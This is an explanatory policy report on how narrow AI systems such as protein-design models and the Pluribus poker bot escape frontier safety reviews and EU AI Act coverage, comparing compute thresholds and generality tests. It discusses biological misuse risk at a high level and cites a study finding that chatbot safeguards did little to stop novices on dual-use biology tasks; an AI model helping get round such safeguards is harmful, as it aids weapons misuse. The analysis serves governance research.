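# Safety review of narrow AI research systems that fall outside frontier AI policies

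## Two routes to release: frontier review and academic publication

Companies that build the largest AI models usually test them for severe risks before releasing them to the public. These models are general-purpose chatbots and agents that write, program and answer questions in most fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) surveys only the risks of general-purpose AI, which it defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts.

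Many AI systems are narrow, meaning they are built for one domain or a small family of tasks, such as playing poker, working out where a photograph was taken, or designing proteins. Narrow systems mostly reach the public the way scientific results do, through a paper, a code repository and a file to download, and this route includes no standard safety test.

Two releases from 2026 show the difference between frontier review and academic publication. On 27 May Biohub (2026), a non-profit biomedical research organisation, released ESMC, a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences instead of text. It also released ESMFold2, which uses ESMC to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins and to help design new ones. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and 36 to 88 per cent of the compact designs worked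 in the laboratory. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released a new large language model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, is more than 300 pages long.

### What a frontier review consists of

Anthropic's tests followed its frontier policy. A frontier policy is a company's published procedure for testing its most capable general-purpose models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies differ a good deal, but most follow the same sequence of steps.

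Frontier review begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm with the AI model and how. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), describes how its members, six large AI developers, build one. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and ask what a model could contribute to it, or start from what the model can do and trace how somebody might misuse it. Anthropic's reviewers used two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, CB-1, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help from the model in making and deploying a known weapon. In the second, CB-2, a well-resourced team develops a new weapon, using the model in place of the world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to recruit.

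The next step is capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can perform the tasks that matter for a threat. Anthropic ran many of these tests on a version of Mythos 5 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, since refusals could hide its capabilities. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed every pair with one, and expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Although the sample was small, Anthropic counted the exercise as its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability.

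The company then compares the results with a threshold, a level of capability that it decided in advance would call for more protection. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. If a model has the capability, the developer must add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going further. In practice the comparison involves a lot of judgement. Anthropic had set a mark of 0.80 for two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one and 0.91 on the other, but Anthropic did not use a formula to turn such scores into a decision. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced new ideas and tended to carry out flawed plans instead of challenging them, but said this decision was much less clear than for earlier models.

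The safeguards depend on the review's findings. For CB-1, they include classifiers (programs that check conversations in real time and block dangerous ones), a bounty for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Because the CB-2 decision was close, Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology. When one of these is triggered in the company's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic then released the guarded version to the public and a version with the relevant safeguards lifted to vetted partners.

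This review is demanding but largely internal. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and one of its officers makes the final determination. Not all frontier policies go as far. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and also found conditions for halting a deployment in nine.

Anthropic's reviewers also used a protein model as a baseline. They gave Mythos 5 a thousand altered versions of the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy and asked which would assemble properly. They had decided in advance to count the result as notable if the model, by reasoning alone, beat a simple application of ESM-2, the predecessor of ESMC. Mythos 5 did, as had every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward. Comparison with existing tools is common in frontier policies, and under several of them developers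 consider how much risk a model adds to what people can already do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such a baseline can rise gradually as many small additions accumulate. The baseline includes freely available narrow systems, whether or not anyone reviewed them.

### How a scientific model reaches the public

In academic release, a research team posts a preprint, a manuscript made public before a journal has reviewed it. At about the same time, the team puts the code in a public repository and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on a hosting site. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run and modify the model. A model card, which briefly describes how the developer built the model and how well it performs, usually accompanies the weights. Peer review, in which a journal asks outside scientists to check the methods and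 claims, tends to come last.

Biohub's release roughly followed the academic route. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* reported a preprint on the day of the announcement. The article quoted no complaint about openness, and other scientists were impressed, especially that ESMFold2 was fully open source. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* page gives the date of the version on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, as 4 June, eight days after the announcement. University laboratories work in much the same way. In *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025), the Institute for Protein Design, a University of Washington laboratory, points readers to GitHub for both the weights and the training code of its newest protein-design tool.

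Whether a model is reviewed before or after release matters for safety. Journal reviewers mainly judge whether a paper's claims hold up. If one of them raises a concern about misuse, people may already have been downloading the model for months, and nobody can recall those copies.

Open weights also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. A laboratory that studies one family of enzymes might fine-tune a small ESMC model on its own measurements. Biohub's *ESMC 6B* model card mentions two smaller versions released for this sort of local use. Fine-tuning is a large part of what makes open models valuable to scientists. It also lets users change a model after release, so the developer's tests describe only the version that was released.

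Biohub is a careful developer and reviewed its release for safety. According to *A world model of protein biology*, Biohub's repository page for the code, a safety team assessed each component before release, looked at comparable open-source tools, and ran evaluations on specific tasks relevant to misuse. Biohub published the full details in an appendix to the paper. Its hosted platform detects and restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, and researchers with a legitimate need can request more access. These restrictions do not apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on a private machine, and the MIT licence on the weights allows nearly any use.

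Both Anthropic and Biohub considered risk, but Anthropic was bound by its public commitment to set thresholds and act if a model crossed them. Biohub chose to do its assessment, and another laboratory could have posted a similar model without one. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a 2024 analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found no US regulation that required developers of such tools to assess the risks.

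### Novices, experts and an ageing division

Biology gets most of the attention in this debate because so much of it is dual use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. In the best-known example, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to design plausible new toxic chemicals. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) cites that demonstration and draws a distinction that has shaped much of the later discussion.

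Sandbrink argues that chatbots mainly help novices do what experts can already do, by explaining published knowledge and troubleshooting experiments. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose biological weapons programme failed, possibly in part because its lead scientist misunderstood things that a chatbot could have explained. Biological models, which are trained mainly on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, help people who are already skilled to go further, in the worst case towards a pathogen more harmful than any found in nature. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time.

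Frontier policies cover both sides of this division. In OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, the "High" threshold concerns helping novices with known threats, while one route to "Critical" is enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Sandbrink associated biological models with a harm close to the second, but companies wrote the thresholds mainly with general-purpose models in mind.

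For a while, the division between the two routes came with some reassurance, because narrow systems such as protein models were hard to use and so few people could misuse them. In 2024, Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they would need both scientific knowledge and programming skill. Halstead also expected general-purpose AI to remove that barrier eventually, as Sandbrink had a year earlier. RAND, a research organisation, now treats this as a practical question. It notes that language-model agents may let people with limited expertise operate biological tools, and that few assessments have examined the two together.

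Evidence from 2026 points towards convergence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models substantially raised novices' performance, often to expert level or beyond, and that the models' safeguards did little to impede them. The novices did the tasks on computers, so the result doesn't show how well they would do at a laboratory bench. Language models are also becoming able to build narrow systems. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* while being 100 times smaller.

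If this continues, "only experts can use it" will be a weaker reason for leaving a biological model unreviewed. Part of the remedy might then lie in the general-purpose model, because a novice who needs a chatbot to operate a protein model still has to get past any effective safeguards the chatbot has.

### Three reasons a system can escape review

Narrow systems can fall outside frontier policies for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

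One reason a narrow research system can fall outside frontier AI policies is that it is not general. Many rules cover only models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. ESMC, for example, can represent almost any protein but cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. The distinction is not always this clear. The Institute for Protein Design calls RFdiffusion3 a "general-purpose tool", meaning that it is general within protein design. Even when a developer has a frontier policy, that policy may not cover its narrow systems. Google DeepMind has a frontier policy and also makes AlphaFold 3, a structure-prediction system, but whether the policy covers AlphaFold depends on the policy's wording.

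Another reason is that the system used little computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. For models of this type a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's learned numbers and tokens are the small units of data it reads, here mostly single amino acids. The largest ESMC model has 6 billion parameters and read 6.2 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Biohub gives 2.37 × 10²³ on the model card. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, some forty times as much.

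Published compute figures can also be wrong. A table on Biohub's ESM Cambrian page lists 1.26 × 10²² FLOP for all three sizes of ESMC, but by the same arithmetic that figure fits only the smallest. This appears to be a copying error, and probably a harmless one. But a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models, and the largest ESMC model falls below it by the listed figure and above it by the calculated one. Halstead objects to such thresholds more fundamentally, because biological tools differ so much from one another that compute may be a poor indicator of which are dangerous.

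The remaining reason is that the developer has no frontier policy. METR's twelve companies include neither Biohub nor any university. Halstead observes that leading biological tools are fairly cheap to make and that their developers are spread across many institutions and countries. A handful of large companies can agree on common practices more easily than hundreds of research groups.

A university's small protein model may fall outside frontier AI policies because it uses too little compute, is not a general model, and was not made by a company with such a policy. Lowering the compute threshold would then not cover it if the rule still applied only to general models, and extending a company's policy to every model it makes would still not cover models made by universities.

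Most narrow systems are harmless, and none of this shows that they generally need a frontier-style review. Halstead worries about some biological tools but says that most present limited risks, and weeks of expert testing would be of little use for a poker program or a predictor of enzyme stability. Testing can also be hazardous. Checking whether a design tool can produce a new pathogen might require someone to make it, unlike checking whether a chatbot can repeat known facts about one. The difficulty is noticing the few exceptions. A company with a frontier policy tests each major model whether or not anyone suspects a danger. On the academic route, a developer, funder or reviewer has to decide to look, preferably before the weights are public.

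Evidence on how often systems go unreviewed, and how much that matters, comes from the wording of policies and laws, the histories of particular releases, counts of published models, studies of how ethics boards and journals review research, measurements of compute, and experiments and expert judgements on the added risk. Most of these sources can establish only that a system went unreviewed. It is harder to learn whether a review would have found anything, and the experiments and expert judgements are the most useful evidence on that question.

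## Which systems company policies and laws cover

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, determines whether AlphaFold 3 needs a frontier review. The policy covers severe risks from "frontier AI models". Its glossary defines these as models that learned from a large data set, "display significant generality", can perform a wide range of distinctive tasks and have high-impact capabilities. Their general abilities in reasoning and in acting as agents must also be close to or exceed those of other Google models.

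AlphaFold 3 does not fit this definition on any ordinary reading, and neither does AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Both are very capable within biology, but the definition contains a generality test, a condition that limits a rule to models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The same definition applies to the word "model" throughout the framework. One risk Google tracks is that models will help somebody develop a biological weapon. Read alone, that description could cover a protein-design tool, but under the glossary it covers only general models.

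Google carries out a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it uses a quicker check to decide whether another full assessment is necessary, and it "may also apply" this check to models that are not on the frontier. The check considers a model's origin, size, modality (the type of data it takes in or produces) and scores on general capability benchmarks. These measures suit smaller language models, but nobody can run a general benchmark on a genome model such as AlphaGenome. The clause therefore allows Google to examine AlphaGenome but gives it little reason to.

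Version 3.1 of the framework also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but not severe, including chemical and biological ones. This change extended the policy to lesser risks, but not to other kinds of models. Google also has safety practices outside the framework, so a model that the framework does not cover may still get some form of review.

Similarly, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers only catastrophic risks from "Frontier AI" in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta says it has published AI research and models for over a decade, partly through its Fundamental AI Research lab, but that the framework describes its approach to "Frontier AI specifically". A specialised scientific model from Meta would presumably come under the company's wider governance instead, which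 includes a mandatory risk review for new launches.

A frontier review can still cover a narrow system that is connected to a general model. Meta will publish a new safety report on an existing model if changes, such as adding tools for biological analysis, materially increase its capabilities in the areas the company tracks. Google tries to test its models together with the kind of software that people are likely to build around them. A company might therefore review a protein model as part of the chatbot that operates it, but not when releasing the protein model's weights on their own.

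OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is for "tracking and preparing for frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", a purpose defined by capabilities instead of kinds of model. One of its three tracked categories is biological and chemical capabilities, which a narrow model could in principle have. But the duty to add safeguards applies to what *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls "covered systems", once they reach High capability. OpenAI was preparing another version of the policy in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

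OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company assesses risks from models that the EU AI Act covers. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how the company's practices align with EU rules and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). A document built on legal categories leaves out whatever the law leaves out, unless the company chooses to go further. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework goes beyond the law in some situations.

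Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Anthropic introduces it as a response to the new risks of "frontier AI models". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), more loosely describes the policy as covering potentially catastrophic risks from the company's models. The difference has had little practical effect so far, since Anthropic's main products are general-purpose language models. It could matter more now that Mythos 5 can train a competitive scientific model with little human help. If Anthropic published such a model, it would have to decide whether the policy applied.

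### The two steps of the EU AI Act

Google's definition closely resembles the wording of the European Union's AI Act, which also makes generality a condition for safety duties. Under the Act, a model must count as a "general-purpose AI model" before it can count as one "with systemic risk". Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many products and services.

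The duties at the two steps are very different. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties for an ordinary general-purpose model mostly concern documents. The provider, usually the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the market, must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires the provider to find out whether its model is dangerous, and providers of open-source models are exempt from some of them.

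That obligation applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. Open-source models are not exempt. But these duties do not apply to a model that is not general-purpose, however dangerous it might be.

Under the Act's current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model can acquire systemic-risk status in two ways. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The second is by designation under Article 51(1)(b). The Commission may designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own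 initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The EU's Digital Omnibus law amended the Act in July 2026 but kept both routes and the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

The Act gives no precise measure of generality. In July 2025 the Commission tried to supply one in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its criterion has two parts, and a model should meet both:

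- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP; and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission took the one-billion figure from recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. It chose compute because it reflects both model size and the amount of data in a single number, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, and left open the option of using benchmarks later.

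The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In the Commission's view, "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It accepted that image and video models usually have a narrower range of capabilities, but included them because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

The criterion is only indicative, so there are exceptions in both directions. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech. It meets both parts of the criterion, since it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same reasoning excludes models that sharpen images or generate music. A model that does not meet the criterion is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks competently.

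The Commission's examples also include chess, video-game and weather models. It assumes each was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, but places them outside the scope because they do not generate language, images from text or video from text. Their narrow range of tasks supports the same conclusion. None of the examples is a biological model, though the weather example also covers models of "physical systems", a phrase that could be stretched to include proteins.

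These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July changes, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold.

### Other rules for narrow and academic systems

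The Act does regulate many narrow systems, based on their intended use. A face-recognition system, for example, can be "high-risk" because the Act lists biometrics as a high-risk area, along with areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. AI in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. Mayer Brown explains that a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A developer who offers a protein-design tool for research is unlikely to have described a purpose on the Act's list. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

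Legislators can also ban a narrow system outright. The Digital Omnibus prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or that depict identifiable people's intimate parts without their consent, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The EU could regulate these very narrow "nudifier" apps because lawmakers already knew the harm and could describe it. But for a biological model released for general research, the worrying use is one its developer never intended and that may never have happened.

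Most other systems face no requirements. When it prepared the Act, the European Commission estimated that about 85 per cent of AI systems would face none.

The Act may also not cover academic developers because it concerns models placed on the EU market, which it defines as supplying them "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A university group that posts free weights for other scientists is probably not engaged in commercial activity. A company that gives away a small model to attract customers for a larger one has a weaker argument. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's research exclusion applies to models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model does not qualify simply because scientists use it after release.

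Developers can also make a narrow model by fine-tuning a general one. Under the guidelines, they take on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold. A developer could fine-tune a general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times the total training compute of the largest ESMC model, without becoming a provider under this rule.

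### Whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model

The most detailed arguments about how these definitions apply concern ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. It works with a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function together. A user supplies what is known, such as part of a sequence or some keywords for a function, and the model fills in the rest. It has three versions, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the larger two are available only through a service with safety filters.

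In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU should regulate ESM3 but probably does not. They base the claim that it should on their judgement that the model could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that they did not measure the effect. Their legal analysis does not depend on it.

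The Act's wording can support either side because it does not settle whether generality within a single field is enough. ESM3 can clearly become part of other software, since researchers already use its outputs to screen and rank proteins. It can generate new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that fits a given structure and label a protein's function. These could be a "wide range of distinct tasks" or several forms of one task, protein modelling.

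The recitals are little help in deciding whether models like ESM3 count as general. Under recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from large amounts of data by self-supervision (predicting missing parts of the data without human labels). Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, and refers to text, audio, images and video. Qureshi and colleagues also cite recital 110, on systemic risks, which include chemical and biological dangers and lower barriers to weapons development. They take this as a sign that the legislators were concerned with more than chatbots. The recital does show concern about biological weapons, but it would apply equally well to a chatbot that helps a novice make one.

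The Commission's guidelines then suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. It accepts function keywords but produces proteins, not human language, and it does not make images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines offer no clear way to treat it as general-purpose. This may be slightly too strong, because the Commission allows that a model can fail the criterion and still be general-purpose. But the Commission describes such models as exceptional, and including ESM3 among them would require deciding that a model can be general within biology alone.

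There is also a problem with the compute figure that Qureshi and colleagues use. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest ESM3, ten times the Commission's threshold, and report that it trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives a very different result:

6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The open version would have had to go through all of its data about 15 times to reach 10²³ FLOP. The same calculation for the 98-billion-parameter version gives about 4.5 × 10²³, so the published figure probably belongs to that version, with some data used more than once. This weakens the argument for the most important case, the open version, which Qureshi and colleagues chose because a malicious user could run it privately. That version most likely fails the Commission's criterion on compute as well as on language.

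### Designation and other ways to close the gap

Qureshi and colleagues see the Commission's power to designate models as the easiest short-term solution. When it designates a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the data, the compute, the number of users, the number of tasks the model can do without further training, and the types of input and output, for which the annex gives "biological sequences" as an example.

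Qureshi and colleagues take this mention to show that the legislators had biological risks in mind. That is a fair inference, but it does not prove that a purely biological model qualifies. The annex is for ranking models that are already general-purpose, so the phrase could refer to a language model that also reads DNA. Article 51 begins with the words "a general-purpose AI model", and the Commission can designate only such models. It would therefore have to interpret "generality" broadly to designate a purely biological model under Article 51(1)(b).

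It would then have to compare ESM3 with "the most advanced models". ESM3 has a tiny range of abilities compared with frontier language models, but it was among the best protein models when it appeared in 2024. Annex XIII refers to the state of the art for each modality, which favours comparing ESM3 with other protein models. However, the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve, so the case for designating ESM3 probably gets weaker each year even if its risks stay the same.

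A designated provider must comply as soon as the Commission informs it, and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation works reasonably well for a model that a company offers through its own service, because the provider can still add filters or restrict access. It would usually come too late for a model with open weights, because the provider can't control copies that people have already downloaded.

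Qureshi and colleagues discuss four remedies, including designation, which they would combine with a revision of the guidelines. The Commission could revise the guidelines on its own. It could drop the language requirement, add an exemption from it, or add a test for models that do a wide range of tasks within one field. Dropping the requirement would bring large chess and weather models within the criterion, and the Commission would have to rely on the exception for narrow models to exclude them. A test for generality within a field would be more precise. Neither change would cover the open version of ESM3 unless the Commission also lowered the compute threshold or treated the model as an exception.

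A more thorough remedy is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would remove the legal difficulty but require new legislation, and the EU has only just finished amending the Act.

The last remedy is to use other laws. EU export controls on dual-use goods cover some biotechnology but not the weights of biological models. Adding them would address transfers to other countries but not misuse inside the EU. Qureshi and colleagues also mention the proposed European Biotech Act, which could require risk assessments for biological tools specifically. Under such a law, no one would need to decide whether a protein model is general, and the duties could suit laboratories better than rules written for chatbot companies.

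### A US threshold for biological models

The United States had a rule of roughly this kind until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, regardless of how general they were. The Commission later chose the same number for its guidelines, but with nearly the opposite effect on biological models, because a model above the threshold must also generate language, images or video to be covered.

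The largest ESM3 model would have exceeded the US compute threshold, but the open version would not. The order therefore solved the problem with the generality test but not the one with the compute threshold. The reporting duty it imposed is also much less than a safety review.

The table below shows how the tests apply to four kinds of system, with separate rows for the largest and the open versions of ESM3. The chess model is the Commission's hypothetical example, and the language model is a hypothetical frontier model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The second column uses the definition in Google's glossary for every system, regardless of who made it.

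| System | Frontier model by company definition | General-purpose by the EU criterion | Systemic risk under the EU Act | US biological threshold (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model, 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No: wrong type of output | No | No: not biological |
| AlphaGenome | No | No: wrong type of output | Only by designation, if generality within biology counts | Only if above 10²³ FLOP |
| ESM3, largest version, about 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No: wrong type of output | Only by designation, if generality within biology counts | Yes |
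| ESM3, open version, about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | No | No: wrong type of output and too little compute | Only by designation, if generality within biology counts | No: too little compute |
| Frontier language model, over 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes, by presumption | No: not mainly biological data |

Unless the Commission uses its power of designation in a new way, ESM3 falls outside both the EU rules and the company definition, as a chess program does. The revoked US threshold did cover ESM3, but only the version that was already behind a filtered service.

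### For and against a generality test

Much of the case for a generality test is that it lets developers be certain whether a model is covered. Developers have to classify their own models, and the European Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check" to limit the burden on them. A laboratory that makes a protein model knows that the model does not generate text or images. Under the guidelines, it can usually classify the model on that basis, without hiring a lawyer or estimating its training compute.

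The Commission also meant to spare academic research. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the draft set the compute threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ FLOP because its examples of models below that level came from academic groups and non-profits that trained them purely for research, and it considered these unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Orrick also notes that meeting the criterion would have created a presumption under the draft, which a developer would have had to rebut, but is now only an indication.

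Without a generality test, a compute threshold would put a large weather model through the same process as a large language model but miss a small protein model. Most narrow systems are harmless, so the paperwork would fall mainly on people whose models pose no severe risk.

The Commission gives general-purpose providers special responsibilities because other businesses build on their models for many purposes and need to know what they are using. This is a good reason to require documentation from these providers, but a much weaker reason to limit safety duties to them, because the harm a model can do does not depend on how many unrelated tasks it can perform. A model that only designed dangerous pathogens would fail the generality test, so its developer would have no duty under the systemic-risk rules to assess the danger.

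Opponents of the test can also question how much certainty it provides. The Act doesn't define "significant generality", and the analysis of ESM3 shows that two reasonable readings can differ widely. In practice, the certainty comes from the Commission's guidelines, which the Commission says it will revise as technology changes. Qureshi and colleagues also cite a 2023 warning by Nelson and Rose that developers might deliberately exploit a narrow scope. For biological models, this seems less pressing than accidental gaps in coverage, since the rules already leave out university groups.

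The burden depends largely on where the generality test is removed. Removing it from the first step would require thousands of laboratories to check their status and some to prepare documents. If an amended Article 51 removed it only from the Commission's power to designate models, nobody would be affected until the Commission designated one. Most scientists would notice no difference, though a developer of an unusually capable biological model would face some uncertainty about whether the Commission might act.

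That developer might then find the duties hard to carry out. Reporting incidents and guarding a model against theft make sense for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. A laboratory that has published its weights cannot see who uses them, and guarding them against theft no longer serves a purpose. Assessing the model itself is the systemic-risk duty that transfers best to academic release.

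## Releases of game agents and other specialised systems

In July 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook announced that their program had beaten professionals at six-player poker and that they would not publish its code. No company had a frontier AI policy at the time, and the EU guidelines that now exclude most game-playing models came six years later. The researchers had to judge the risks and decide how to respond themselves. Over the next few years, the developers of other well-known specialised systems had to do the same, and they reached quite different answers.

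### Pluribus and online poker

The program Pluribus plays no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players hold hidden cards and can bet as much as they have. Earlier programs had beaten top players only one at a time.

Pluribus learned by self-play, without any human games to copy. Facebook AI (2019) explained the method in an announcement. Copies of the program begin by playing each other at random. After each simulated hand, the algorithm goes back over one player's decisions and works out what the alternatives would have earned. It keeps a running total, called counterfactual regret, for each possible action:

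new regret = old regret + (value of the action − value of the current strategy).

If calling a bet would have earned 50 chips when the current strategy earned 20 on average, the algorithm adds 30 to the regret for calling and calls more often in similar situations. Over many hands, this produces a "blueprint" for the whole game. The blueprint is coarse because poker has too many situations to store separately, so the program has to treat similar ones as identical.

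During a real game, Pluribus improves on the blueprint by searching a few moves ahead. It assumes that each player might finish the hand by following the blueprint or by leaning towards folding, calling or raising. It also works out how it would play every hand it could be holding before acting on the one it has. This leads it to bluff, because an opponent can easily read a player who bets only with good cards.

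The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against thirteen professionals, five at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million. It won about five big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Facebook AI called this a very strong result against such opponents.

Training Pluribus, a six-player poker program, took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost less than $150 at normal cloud prices. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) puts the total at 12,400 core hours, compared with around 15 million for Libratus, the same researchers' two-player program from 2017. Pluribus plays a harder game but used about 1,200 times less compute, too little for any plausible compute threshold to have caught it.

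*Why Facebook's Card Shark Poker Bot Won't Ruin the Game* (Pressman, 2019) reports that the team decided not to put the bot online or release its code. Noam Brown, one of the bot's two creators, told Business Insider that this was "in part because of the potential impact on the poker community". People play poker for money, and the researchers judged that the risk of releasing the code outweighed the benefits. They did publish pseudocode outlining the program's main components so that other scientists could follow the method.

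This was a sensible compromise, but probably a weak barrier. A skilled programmer with the pseudocode needed time and expertise to rebuild Pluribus, but hardly any money. Brown also thought similar software could run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse.

Safety may not have been the only reason to keep the code private, since its owners were free to develop it commercially. Much of it came from the laboratory of Tuomas Sandholm, the other creator, who had founded two companies with exclusive licences to the laboratory's technology. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Strategic Machine applies the technology to poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot applies it to defence and intelligence. The partners agreed not to use the poker-specific code for defence, but they could otherwise use it as they wished.

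The team thoroughly tested how well Pluribus played and considered one possible harm, which was to online poker. Facebook AI also pointed out that the techniques were not specific to poker and might help with fraud prevention and cybersecurity. Neither announcement describes any assessment of misuse in those fields, though such an assessment would probably have found little, given what Pluribus could do in 2019.

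Poker bots were a business before Pluribus and have continued to trouble online sites. A 2024 Bloomberg investigation by Kit Chellel traced one of the largest operations to a group of students in Siberia who had started building bots years earlier. Professionals were also already studying with commercial "solvers", programs that calculate near-optimal play. Withholding Pluribus's code may have spared poker sites a wave of cheap copies in 2019, but nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

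### How Cicero was meant to be honest

Facebook, by then renamed Meta, made the opposite choice with its next famous game agent. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which plays a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. Players negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. Agreements are not binding, but players usually need an ally to make progress, so they have to persuade people who have good reason to distrust them.

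Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

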